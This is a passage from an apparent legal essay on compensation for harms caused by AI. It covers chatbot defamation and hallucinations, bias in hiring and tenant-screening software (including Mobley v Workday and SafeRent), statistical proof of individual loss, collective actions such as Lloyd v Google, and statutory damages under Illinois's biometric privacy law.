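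A German injunction covers more than one sentence, since it also forbids statements with essentially the same meaning. That is important with a language model, which words its answers differently each time. Even so, the cheapest way to comply is to stop showing AI Overviews for searches that include the publisher's name. OpenAI seems to have chosen something similar for Hood. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write his name. A filter like this protects one person and leaves the model just as likely to invent a conviction for the next. (It also suppresses true statements about Hood, including that he exposed the scandal.)

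American damages could give developers a better reason to improve the model itself. An award of even a tenth of Wolf River's estimate would cost Google far more than a filter, and other companies that lost contracts could also sue. However, under the reasoning in *Walters*, a developer that takes the usual precautions owes nothing for the errors that remain, so it has a reason to keep up with the industry but not to do better. Public figures mostly have to show that the developer ignored a complaint, so developers would probably respond to their claims by adding filters.

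English law might create the strongest incentive, because claimants don't have to prove carelessness and, if they win, get damages as well as an injunction. But that depends on whether courts treat developers as publishers, which no English court seems to have decided in a case about a chatbot.

### The hallucinations that never come to light

In all these countries, defamation law covers a hallucination only if it is about an identifiable person or company and someone else has seen it. Defamation law cannot help a user who acts on a wrong tax deadline, and Wolf River would have no case over a false claim that solar installers in general cheat their customers.

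Victims must also find out about a false statement before they can sue over it. A newspaper leaves copies that anyone can check, but a chatbot's answer may appear only once, to one user. Wolf River found out because customers explained why they were cancelling, and Starbuck because an opponent published what Meta's AI had produced. Even then, proof can be difficult. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two people who approached him about Google's claims would probably have to be named and questioned, and that this could be a problem.

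An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant and gets a false report of a criminal conviction has little reason to mention it to her. He can send her a standard rejection letter, and she will probably assume that someone else was better qualified.

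## Bias and the proof of an individual loss

If an employer's software ranks everyone of a certain age slightly too low, a rejected applicant of that age has no particular statement to complain about, as she would if she had discovered a false accusation. Her rejection letter looks like everyone else's. Discrimination law is the main route to compensation for this kind of bias. It lets claimants argue from statistics about a group, and in much of Europe it compensates hurt feelings without requiring a medical diagnosis. But even statistics that prove the bias may not show which applicants it harmed.

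### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination*, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. A program that deducts points for the word "women's" in a CV is an example. Unlike European law, American law requires intent.

*Indirect discrimination*, called *disparate impact* in the United States, occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it. An employer can justify the practice in the EU by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, and in the United States by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Much AI bias is probably of this kind, because a program that has no data on an applicant's race can still respond to a college or postcode that correlates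 with it.

Older cases about opaque human decisions show what can shift the burden of proof to the employer in the EU and the UK, and they apply rather well to software. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average, and nobody outside management could tell how the company calculated pay supplements. The CJEU held that the company had to prove that its system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a software engineer without an interview. She had no right to learn whom it had hired instead, but the company's refusal to disclose anything could count against it.

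In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that older and ethnic minority civil servants passed less often than others, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. The employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. An applicant with a low score from an AI system could likewise rely on a group difference without explaining it, provided she can get figures for the whole group.

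### What a successful claim pays

British employment tribunals compensate injury to feelings in three ranges, named after *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2002). For claims filed in the year from April 2025, the lowest range ran from £1,200 to £12,100, and the highest ended at £60,700, though awards in the most serious cases could exceed that. Tribunals can award money for unintentional indirect discrimination, but they must first consider other remedies, such as recommending that the employer change its procedure.

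Section 15 of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) gives rejected applicants "appropriate" compensation for non-material damage, even if the employer was not at fault. Someone who would not have got the job in a fair procedure can receive at most three months' pay. In 2020 the Federal Labour Court considered about one and a half months' pay appropriate for a disabled applicant whom a public employer had not invited to an interview. Applicants normally have only two months after the rejection to claim, and they may not discover in that time that software was involved.

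EU law requires sanctions for discrimination to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, whereas deterrence may not affect an award under Article 82 of the GDPR. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the CJEU accepted a German limit of three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, provided the employer has to prove this. But it rejected a limit of six months' pay for all the applicants together. An employer whose hiring filter discriminates against thousands of people therefore cannot rely on a low overall cap.

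American federal law is less generous. Employees can get damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional, and for most such claims the law caps distress and punitive damages together at 300,000 dollars, even for the largest employers. Employees who prove only disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, can get lost pay and a court order to stop the practice.

### Mobley v. Workday

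The leading American case tests whether applicants can sue the developer as well as the employer. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of organisations. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

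Workday argued that it only sells software and that its customers do the hiring. The federal statutes apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be such an agent if its customers had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing applicants.

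Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this do not intend to discriminate, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the law did not cover the vendor. The theory does not make a company liable for supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. It still reaches further up the supply chain than the decision against Air Canada, which made only the deployer pay.

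In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other people over 40 so that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and that employers used the software differently. Lin answered in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the main issue, whether the recommendations disadvantage older people, is the same for all of them. Their injury is having to compete "on unequal footing", so they can seek an order against the practice without showing that they would have got a job. Their qualifications may still affect damages, which Lin suggested dealing with individually at a later stage.

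Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin did not accept the number of possible victims as a reason not to notify them. Applicants could not know which employers had switched on the AI features, so she later let Workday give a list of those employers to an independent administrator, HR Dive reports.

Two rulings in 2026 mostly favoured the plaintiffs. In March, according to HR Dive, Lin confirmed that the federal age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims by applicants as well as employees. In June she allowed claims under California law, even by people who live and apply outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the screening from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under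 this law Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that Lin let one plaintiff argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a class action, which would also cover race, sex and disability. By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday asked Lin to split it into individual lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which the data do not contain, and gave no opinion on causation.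 Applicants also describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not.

The comparison between employers is a good reason not to infer bias from many rejections. Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). That is about 13 applications per offer, so most people who apply often will be rejected many times. But the comparison does not show that the scores were fair. To test that, an expert would have to compare the scores of older and younger applicants, perhaps estimating age from graduation years, as Lin suggested in 2025. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

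### The SafeRent settlement

A similar lawsuit over housing has already led to a payment. SafeRent scores prospective tenants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, sued after a landlord in Massachusetts rejected her because of her score. The score did not account for vouchers, although public agencies pay on average more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cohen Milstein. Landlords could not adjust the score to include vouchers.

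SafeRent argued, much as Workday did, that landlords made the final decision. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the Justice Department supported the tenants on this point and that the judge refused to dismiss those claims. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. Under the *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024), the settlement covers voucher holders in Massachusetts who were refused housing because of their score, with a separate class for Black and Hispanic applicants.

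SafeRent also agreed to restrict its product for five years. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), the company will stop including certain scores and accept-or-decline recommendations in its reports, and landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. This removes the particular error for future applicants, which matters more to them than a share of the money would.

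The tenants had two advantages over most victims of a biased filter. They could identify information that the score ignored, and Massachusetts law specifically protects people who receive housing assistance. The case settled, so it does not establish that SafeRent broke the law.

### Federal policy since 2025

The US government supported the plaintiffs in both cases, but would be unlikely to do so now. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had relied on its own AI guidance when it backed Mobley. It has since deleted that guidance. The EEOC also gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending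 complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal funds.

The order does not change the statutes, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment statute in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it for age discrimination in 2005. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, has supported Mobley's use of the theory, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. But private lawsuits do not fully replace an agency that can demand an employer's records. Few applicants have sued over hiring software so far, and Claims Journal suggests this may be partly because many do not know when an employer uses it.

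Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can no longer use AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City's law on hiring software allows penalties of up to 1,500 dollars per violation, but rejected applicants do not receive that money.

### A certain bias without a provable victim

Suppose that 10,000 women apply to a large employer. A fair filter would call back 1,000 of them, but the employer's filter calls back only 800. Random variation would typically account for a difference of about 30, so a shortfall of 200 is practically certain evidence of bias. (Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate suggests disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If the filter calls back 10 percent of men, the women's 8 percent is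 exactly on the line, but a court can also rely on the statistical evidence.)

To recover lost wages under the ordinary rules, a woman must prove on the balance of probabilities (that is, as more likely than not) that the bias cost her a callback. The filter rejected 9,200 women. If a fair filter would have chosen 200 of them, the probability that the bias cost any one of them a callback is 200 divided by 9,200, or about 2.2 percent. All 9,200 claims would fail, although the employer certainly harmed 200 of the women.

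The number of victims could be higher, because 200 is only the net difference. If the filter rejected 500 women who deserved a callback and called back 300 who did not, the probability would be 5.4 percent. Even if it rejected all 1,000 deserving women and called back 800 others, the probability would be only 10.9 percent.

More generally, let *f* be the share of applicants that a fair system would accept and *b* the share that the biased one accepts. The probability that a rejected person lost out because of the bias is then at least (*f* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). If a fair system would accept few people, this figure stays low however bad the bias is. For example, if a fair system would accept 10 percent of 10,000 women and a biased filter rejected them all, the probability that any one of them lost out because of the bias would be only 10 percent.

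Lending can produce the opposite result. If a fair system would approve 80 percent of borrowers and a biased one approves 50 percent, the formula gives a 60 percent probability that bias caused a given rejection. Of 10,000 borrowers, all 5,000 who were rejected could then prove causation and claim in full, although a fair system might have approved only 3,000 of them. As a group, the borrowers would receive too much compensation, while the job applicants would receive none under the same standard of proof.

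Individual evidence can improve these odds. An expert can correct the bias in a filter and run it again on the same applications, which is impossible with a human recruiter's decision. A woman who was just below the cut-off might then have a good case, while one near the bottom would have none. This works only if the employer kept the applications and the model. The parties may also disagree about what the corrected filter should look like, since two equally accurate and fair filters can choose different people. Rerunning the filter will therefore often narrow the group of possible victims without identifying all the actual ones.

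### What different rules would pay

To compare the alternatives, suppose that one callback in five leads to a job, and that a successful applicant would have earned 20,000 euros more than she did elsewhere. Each lost callback then costs a woman 4,000 euros on average, and the 200 lost callbacks cost 800,000 euros in total.

Under *loss of a chance*, the lost opportunity is itself the damage, and the court multiplies the probability of the benefit by its value. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), one of 50 finalists in a theatre manager's competition for 12 acting jobs missed the final selection because her invitation arrived too late. She could not show that she would have won, but she kept her award of £100. British employment tribunals also use percentages. In *Vento*, the tribunal found a 75 percent chance that the claimant would have stayed in the police until retirement.

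A rejected applicant with a 2.2 percent chance of having lost a callback would get about 87 euros. An English court might call such a small chance speculative and award nothing. It could also require her to prove that the filter would have selected her, because that is a question of fact and not of chance. The House of Lords awarded nothing in the medical case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), although a late diagnosis had reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent. French courts compensate lost chances more readily than English courts, while German courts generally do not compensate them.

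*Proportional liability* also gives each claimant 87 euros. The damage is the lost callback, and the defendant pays a share equal to the probability that it caused the loss. The Principles of European Tort Law would allow this where the other possible cause, such as weak qualifications, lies within the claimant's own sphere. If everyone claims, the employer pays 800,000 euros, which is the right total. But about 98 percent of it goes to women who lost nothing, and each real victim gets 87 euros instead of 4,000.

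American courts have accepted this imprecision in some employment cases. When New York City's firefighter exams of 1999 and 2002 disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, a federal court estimated how many more of them the city would have hired with fair exams. In 2014 the city agreed to pay about 98 million dollars. Many more people shared the money than would have been hired. This approach is probably the best model for a biased hiring filter, because it bases the total on the harm without requiring 9,200 decisions to be reconstructed.

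*Market-share liability* helps claimants who can prove that they were injured but not who injured them. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed tumours after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they could not tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each defendant according to its share of the market. This does not solve the problem of the rejected women, who know whose filter was used but cannot show that it harmed them. The rule might help someone who could prove that a biased filter led to her rejection but not which vendor supplied it. Even then, it would fit less well than in *Sindell*, because the manufacturers had all sold essentially the same drug, while one vendor's filter may be biased and another's fair.

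Finally, a court can compensate a claimant for the unfair procedure itself, without proof of a lost job. The table uses the lowest British sum for 2025 and, for Germany, one and a half months' pay at 3,000 euros a month.

| Rule | Each rejected woman | Total if all 9,200 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of lost wages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss of a chance | 87 euros, or nothing if too speculative | 800,000 euros |
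| Proportional liability | 87 euros | 800,000 euros |
| Market-share liability | Nothing | Nothing |
| British award for injury to feelings | £1,200 | About £11 million |
| German compensation under the AGG | 4,500 euros | About 41 million euros |

The last two totals are far above the lost wages, but they compensate a different harm. An employer would reply that almost all of the women would have failed anyway. That is a strong answer to a claim for wages, but a weaker one to a claim for injury to feelings if the court considers the biased scoring itself a disadvantage, as Lin did when she described the injury in *Mobley*. A British or German court might still award less than these sums to someone whose score had barely changed, and it is unclear whether all 9,200 would qualify. In Germany, Workday's customers would be easier to sue than Workday itself, because section 15 of the AGG applies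 to employers.

### Bias outside discrimination law

Some bias affects how people see a group without causing any particular member to lose a job or a flat. In 2023 Bloomberg journalists asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of judges, and only about 3 percent of the results appeared to show women, although women make up about a third of American judges. Millions of such pictures may reinforce the idea that judges are men. But a woman who wants to be a judge cannot prove that the pictures affected her, and they don't defame her, because they don't identify her.

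EU law sometimes allows a claim without an identifiable victim. An Italian lawyer said in a radio interview that he would never hire gay people at his firm, although he was not recruiting at the time. An Italian court ordered him to pay 10,000 euros to an association that defends gay people's rights, and in 2020 the CJEU held that EU law permits such a claim. The remark counted as discrimination because it concerned access to jobs. The same rule might cover a message from a company's recruitment chatbot that the company prefers young men. It almost certainly would not cover a general chatbot's output that women are bad engineers, because that chatbot does not represent an employer.

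Other victims are identifiable, but discrimination law does not cover their group or the sector they complain about. EU law prohibits racial discrimination in employment, education, housing and other services, but it covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. National law often goes further. Germany's AGG, for example, also covers private insurance, but generally not decisions by public authorities such as the police.

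Poverty is not a protected characteristic under EU discrimination law, and most filters can lawfully reject people for reasons that have little to do with merit. An applicant whom a program marks down for using a cheap email provider has a claim only if she can connect the rule to a protected characteristic such as age or race. The SafeRent tenants' claim also depended on where they lived. American federal housing law does not protect voucher holders as such, so in a state without a rule like Massachusetts's, a white tenant with the same voucher and the same low score might have had no claim.

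## Many small losses: collective actions and fixed sums

Even someone with a good case may lose money by bringing it. As the American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". If German law gave a claim to one of the million users who each lost 50 euros on a chatbot's wrong advice, the court fee would be about 120 euros, and each side's lawyer would cost about 180 euros at the statutory rate. The loser pays for everything, so she would recover 50 euros if she won and owe about 480 if she lost. On average, she would gain by suing only if her chance of winning were above 90 percent, even without counting her time. An English claimant risks less, because the loser of a small claim does not normally pay for the winner's lawyer, but she would have to pay about 60 pounds in court fees upfront to recover less than 45.

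Many of the million will not know that they have lost anything. The saver who chose the worse of two accounts because a chatbot gave a made-up interest rate may never compare them again. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, but developers have no general duty to notify users who received a wrong answer.

A collective action at least reduces the cost per user. If one lawsuit for all one million users cost 5 million euros, each user's share would be 5 euros, a tenth of their 50-euro loss.

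### What the members of a group must have in common

An *opt-in action* covers only people who join it, while an *opt-out action* covers everyone affected except those who leave. Opt-in actions can therefore cover far fewer people. After an employee of the British supermarket chain Morrisons leaked payroll data, about 5,500 of the 100,000 people potentially affected joined a group claim, which failed in 2020, according to JD Supra's *Lloyd v Google*. Judges can keep an opt-in case manageable by hearing a few sample claimants first, as in the English trial over hacked file-transfer software.

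One lawsuit can replace many only if the members' claims raise the same questions. In *Wal-Mart v Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million female employees sue together for discrimination, because thousands of local managers had decided their pay and promotions. Claimants can more easily sue together when a single program made the decisions, which helped the applicants in *Mobley*.

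A leaked database is probably the easiest case for a collective action, since one security failure exposed everybody's records. Wrong advice from a chatbot is harder to litigate collectively. If a million users received it, they can all argue that the developer tested the chatbot carelessly, but they did not all get the same wording, and they differ in whether they believed the answer and what they did next.

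### Why Lloyd v Google failed

Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner backed by a commercial funder, accused Google of secretly tracking some 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales in 2011 and 2012 so that advertisers could target them. Because England has no general opt-out action outside competition law, Lloyd relied on an old procedure that lets one person represent others with the "same interest" in a claim. He suggested damages of £750 per person, or about £3 billion in total.

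In *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the claim proceed. It accepted that a representative can claim damages if the court can calculate them on a basis common to everyone represented. But the data protection act that applied to the case compensated only financial loss or distress caused by an infringement. Lloyd had deliberately avoided proving either for any individual, because the evidence would have differed from person to person. He would also have had to show what Google had done with each person's data.

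The court pointed out that Lloyd could have proceeded in two stages, first establishing that Google had broken the law and then leaving each user to claim compensation. Lloyd probably rejected this because it would not have been profitable. The first stage brings in no money for a funder, and in the second each user would have to weigh a small sum against the cost of proving the claim. Harbord and Owen, in *Lloyd v Google [2021] UKSC 50*, thought the practical difficulties could make the approach unviable. Pinsent Masons expected funders to lose interest in similar claims against TikTok, Facebook and Marriott that had been waiting for the judgment.

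The UK GDPR, which now applies, expressly covers non-material damage, but a claimant must still show what happened to each person's data. Other torts do not easily avoid this problem, as *Prismall v Google* (2024) shows. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that detects kidney injury. One patient tried to sue on behalf of all of them for misuse of private information. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because it could rely only on facts that were true of every patient, and those facts were too slight to support it.

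A collective action over a complete leak of a chatbot's stored conversations might fare slightly better, since the same thing would have happened to every user's data. But some users will have asked about pasta and others about an HIV test, so a uniform sum would have to be low enough to fit the least sensitive conversations.

### The EU directive and its Dutch and German versions

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, sue companies on behalf of consumers. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR, product liability rules and, more recently, the AI Act.

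This addition will do less for compensation than one might hope. A consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a breach of the AI Act, but the directive does not create any new right to money, and neither does the Act. The million users would therefore need another law on the list. Their best chance is probably the directive on unfair commercial practices, which since 2022 has required member states to give consumers access to compensation for harm from misleading marketing. If the developer had advertised its chatbot as reliable on tax, users might recover a pure economic loss that German tort law would otherwise leave with them. (The rejected job applicant may not benefit at all, because it is doubtful that she counts as a consumer.)

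Member states may choose between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. The Netherlands has had an opt-out action for damages since 2020, which a foundation or association can bring for all affected residents. The GDPR may prevent its use for data claims, since Article 80 seems to let an organisation seek compensation only for people who have authorised it. A Rotterdam court asked the CJEU about this in 2025, in a case against Amazon. If each person must give authorisation, the Dutch action will be less useful for data claims, where EU law is most generous about non-material damage.

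Germany chose an opt-in system in 2023. Consumers can register free of charge until three weeks after the hearing ends, so they can see how the case is going before deciding whether to join. If the claims are essentially alike, the court can order the company to pay a total sum, which an administrator distributes.

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, brought a different kind of action against Meta in December 2024, over the scraped Facebook data. It asked a court in Hamburg only to establish Meta's liability. Registered users would then have to claim their own damages, which the Federal Court of Justice had suggested could be about 100 euros each. This resembles the two-stage procedure that Lloyd rejected, except that a consumer organisation pays for the first stage and does not need a profit. Registration also stops users' claims from expiring while the case continues.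 But if only one percent of the six million Germans affected registered and won, Meta would owe 6 million euros instead of 600 million.

German consumers do register when more money is at stake. In 2020, Volkswagen agreed to pay up to 830 million euros to about 260,000 diesel owners who had joined an action of the same kind, or more than 3,000 euros each.

### The Latvian road traffic authority

The theft of data from Latvia's road traffic authority in August 2026 shows what happens when a leak affects most of a country and nobody sues on everyone's behalf. The theft had no known connection with AI. *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the hackers obtained payment receipts going back to 2008, with identity numbers, licence plates and some addresses. The receipts covered about two-thirds of the population. The authority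 had not met several mandatory security requirements, and its supervisory board resigned.

Giving every victim 100 euros would cost 120 million euros, but by 11 September only about 5,000 people, or 0.4 percent of victims, had asked for compensation, according to nra.lv's *Kiberuzbrukums CSDD* (2026). Paying only those people 100 euros each would cost the authority about 500,000 euros.

Most of them want far more. The authority's spokesman said that the requests ranged from a couple of thousand euros to perhaps 10,000. One lawyer described 10,000 as the legal maximum for non-material damage, then claimed it himself. Another lawyer asked for 500. A lawyer quoted in LA.LV's *Drīzāk simti, nevis tūkstoši!* (2026) expects hundreds of euros, not thousands. Even paying all 5,000 of them 10,000 euros each would cost 50 million euros, less than half the cost of giving everyone 100 euros.

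The authority considers it too early to discuss payment while the data protection inspectorate is investigating. The inspectorate replies that victims don't have to wait for its findings, but that each must prove harm and a causal link. If even a tenth of them went to the administrative courts, there would be 120,000 cases.

Ineta Ziemele, the EU judge who thinks that all of the victims have a right to compensation, accepts that the state could not handle so many lawsuits. Daily Baltic reports that she suggested waiving vehicle inspection fees instead. A waiver would miss people who have sold their cars and would value everyone's distress equally, but it would reach far more than 5,000 victims, and none of them would need a form or a lawyer. It seems a good solution for a body that deals with the same people every year. A chatbot developer could do something similar by crediting its subscribers'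 accounts.

### Fixed sums under the Illinois biometric law

Statutory damages require no proof of loss, so they avoid the question on which Lloyd lost. Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face geometry. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, a negligent violation costs 1,000 dollars and a reckless or intentional one 5,000, or the actual damage if that is greater. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can claim these sums without any injury beyond the violation itself.

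The fixed sums have led to far larger payments than European data claims have. Facebook settled a class action over its face recognition for 650 million dollars. About 1.6 million claimants received roughly 400 dollars each, four times what the German court suggested for a scraped phone number.

Multiplying a fixed sum by the number of claims can produce an excessive total. The burger chain White Castle had employees scan their fingers to use its computers. In *Cothron v White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan created a new claim. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reports White Castle's estimate that it could owe 9,500 current and former employees more than 17 billion dollars, which the company called "annihilative liability". That is about 1.8 million dollars per employee, although the scans had caused no known fraud.

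The court answered this objection by saying that trial judges may choose a lower sum (Inside Class Actions, *New BIPA claims accrue with every scan or transmission of biometric information*, 2023). Judges do use this power. In the first BIPA case to reach a jury, a judge ordered a railway to pay 228 million dollars, or 5,000 dollars for each of 45,600 truck drivers. He later set the sum aside because damages were discretionary, and the railway settled for 75 million. But this discretion offers limited reassurance to a company that must decide whether to settle before it knows what the judge will do.

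In August 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. Under this rule, White Castle's exposure would be 9.5 million dollars for negligence or 47.5 million for recklessness. The amendment treats collection and disclosure separately, so a company that also passed the data on might owe a second sum. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases that were already pending. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, reports that one of those plaintiffs had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times, worth up to 7.5 million dollars when each scan counted separately. The limit reduces his maximum recovery to 5,000 dollars.

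The totals can still be very large if a product has millions of users. In September 2026 a judge refused to end a class action over the faceprints that Apple's Photos app makes to group pictures of the same person, but removed one of three groups from the case. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that encrypting the data in the cloud did not exempt Apple from the law. AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) describes it as a 32.5-billion-dollar case. At 5,000 dollars a person, that would be 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois.

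Limiting damages to one payment per person is sensible, since the number of scans is a poor measure of the harm. But 1,000 dollars looks more like a penalty than compensation when the fingerprint never left the employer's computer.

### A stake in Clearview AI

Clearview AI could not have paid such sums. The company built a search engine for faces from photographs it scraped from websites, more than 60 billion of them according to National Law Review. People across the United States sued, and the mediator said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The parties settled for a payment equal to a 23 percent stake in the company, due when the company went public or was sold. At a January 2024 valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million.

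Members from Illinois were to receive ten shares each, members from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If the database contained every American and all of them claimed, each share would be worth about 7 cents. An Illinois resident would then get 70 cents for a violation for which the statute sets damages of 1,000 dollars. If one person in a hundred claimed, the same resident would get about 70 dollars, before lawyers' fees.

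The settlement placed no new restrictions on Clearview's business. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred it from selling access to most private companies. Public Citizen, a consumer group representing two objectors, argued that victims should not have to profit from the activity they were suing over. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors.

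In July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval of the settlement because of how the shares were divided. In *In re Clearview AI*, Judge Hamilton (2026) accepted that a stake in the company can be fair compensation, since the alternative was a substantial risk of bankruptcy. But every representative who had agreed to the settlement belonged to one of the groups that received five or ten shares, so nobody had bargained for the people who received one. The ten-to-one ratio may be right, since Illinois residents have by far the strongest claims, but a court cannot tell without hearing from the others. All eight original representatives had also refused the deal before new ones replaced them, which Hamilton called a potential "red flag".

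The case is back before the trial court, more than six years after a newspaper first exposed the company. When an AI developer has little money and a very large database, a fixed sum per person mainly determines how the victims divide the money available.

### TransUnion v Ramirez

US federal law also provides fixed sums of 100 to 1,000 dollars for wilful violations of its credit reporting statute. But since 2021 many people have been unable to claim them in federal court. The credit bureau TransUnion compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked anyone with a similar name as a potential match. Sergio Ramirez learned that he had been marked when a car dealer refused to sell him a car in his own name. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same mark in their files.

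A jury awarded each class member about 984 dollars in statutory damages and 6,353 in punitive damages, for a total of more than 60 million dollars. An appeals court reduced the total to about 40 million, as JD Supra's *No injury class actions* recounts.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that only 1,853 class members suffered a concrete injury from the false mark, because TransUnion had sent their reports to third parties during the period at issue. The other 6,332 had the same mark in their files, but no business had seen it. At the reduced rate of about $4,900 each, the award for the 1,853 would be roughly $9 million. The vote was five to four, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*.

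The majority compared the mark to a defamatory letter written and left in a drawer. The comparison is persuasive about reputation, but Congress had required credit bureaus to take care before anyone was hurt, and the ruling gives them less reason to do so. The ruling matters for AI because developers and data brokers can hold millions of automated scores that nobody has requested yet. A person whom a screening program has wrongly marked as a criminal cannot claim the sum fixed by federal law in federal court until a landlord or employer sees the report, and the person may have lost a flat by then.

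State courts do not have to follow this rule. Illinois courts hear BIPA claims from people who suffered no injury beyond the violation itself, so a company that gets a case out of federal court may face the same claimants in state court.

### State attorneys general

A state can sue without finding a representative victim, persuading a court to certify a class or waiting for anyone to join. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued it in October. Arbitration clauses do not stop these suits, because the states never accepted OpenAI's terms.

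Texas has a biometric law similar to that of Illinois, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to 25,000 dollars per violation. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas 1.4 billion dollars over face recognition, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. The Texas money went to the state, while Facebook users in Illinois received 400 dollars each.

Attorneys general have also dealt with hallucinations. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital records, advertised an error rate of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general thought this figure was probably inaccurate, and in 2024 the company promised to be more open about the limits of its products but paid nothing.

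Consumer protection laws in many states allow courts to order refunds. Refunds work well for subscriptions, because every customer's loss is the monthly price and the company knows where to send the money. They work much less well for distress, or for losses that depend on what the user did with the answer. Since April 2025, the British competition authority has been able to order compensation for breaches of consumer law without going to court. This power might be useful if a company had misdescribed a chatbot to all its customers.

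Public enforcement depends on officials choosing to act. Attorneys general have limited staff and most stand for election, so they have reason to pursue a popular cause, such as a chatbot's effect on children, before a harm like a wrong tax deadline. An office can also change policy after an election, as the federal government did on disparate impact.

### Who would get the money

Losses of 50 euros are trivial to most people but can add up to 50 million euros, and a developer is no less careless for harming many customers slightly instead of a few badly. Companies often object that small claims are trivial, which is more convincing when nobody has lost anything. Illinois has decided that people deserve payment even then if their fingerprints are taken without consent. A legislature can legitimately choose this, but the payment is hard to defend as compensation.

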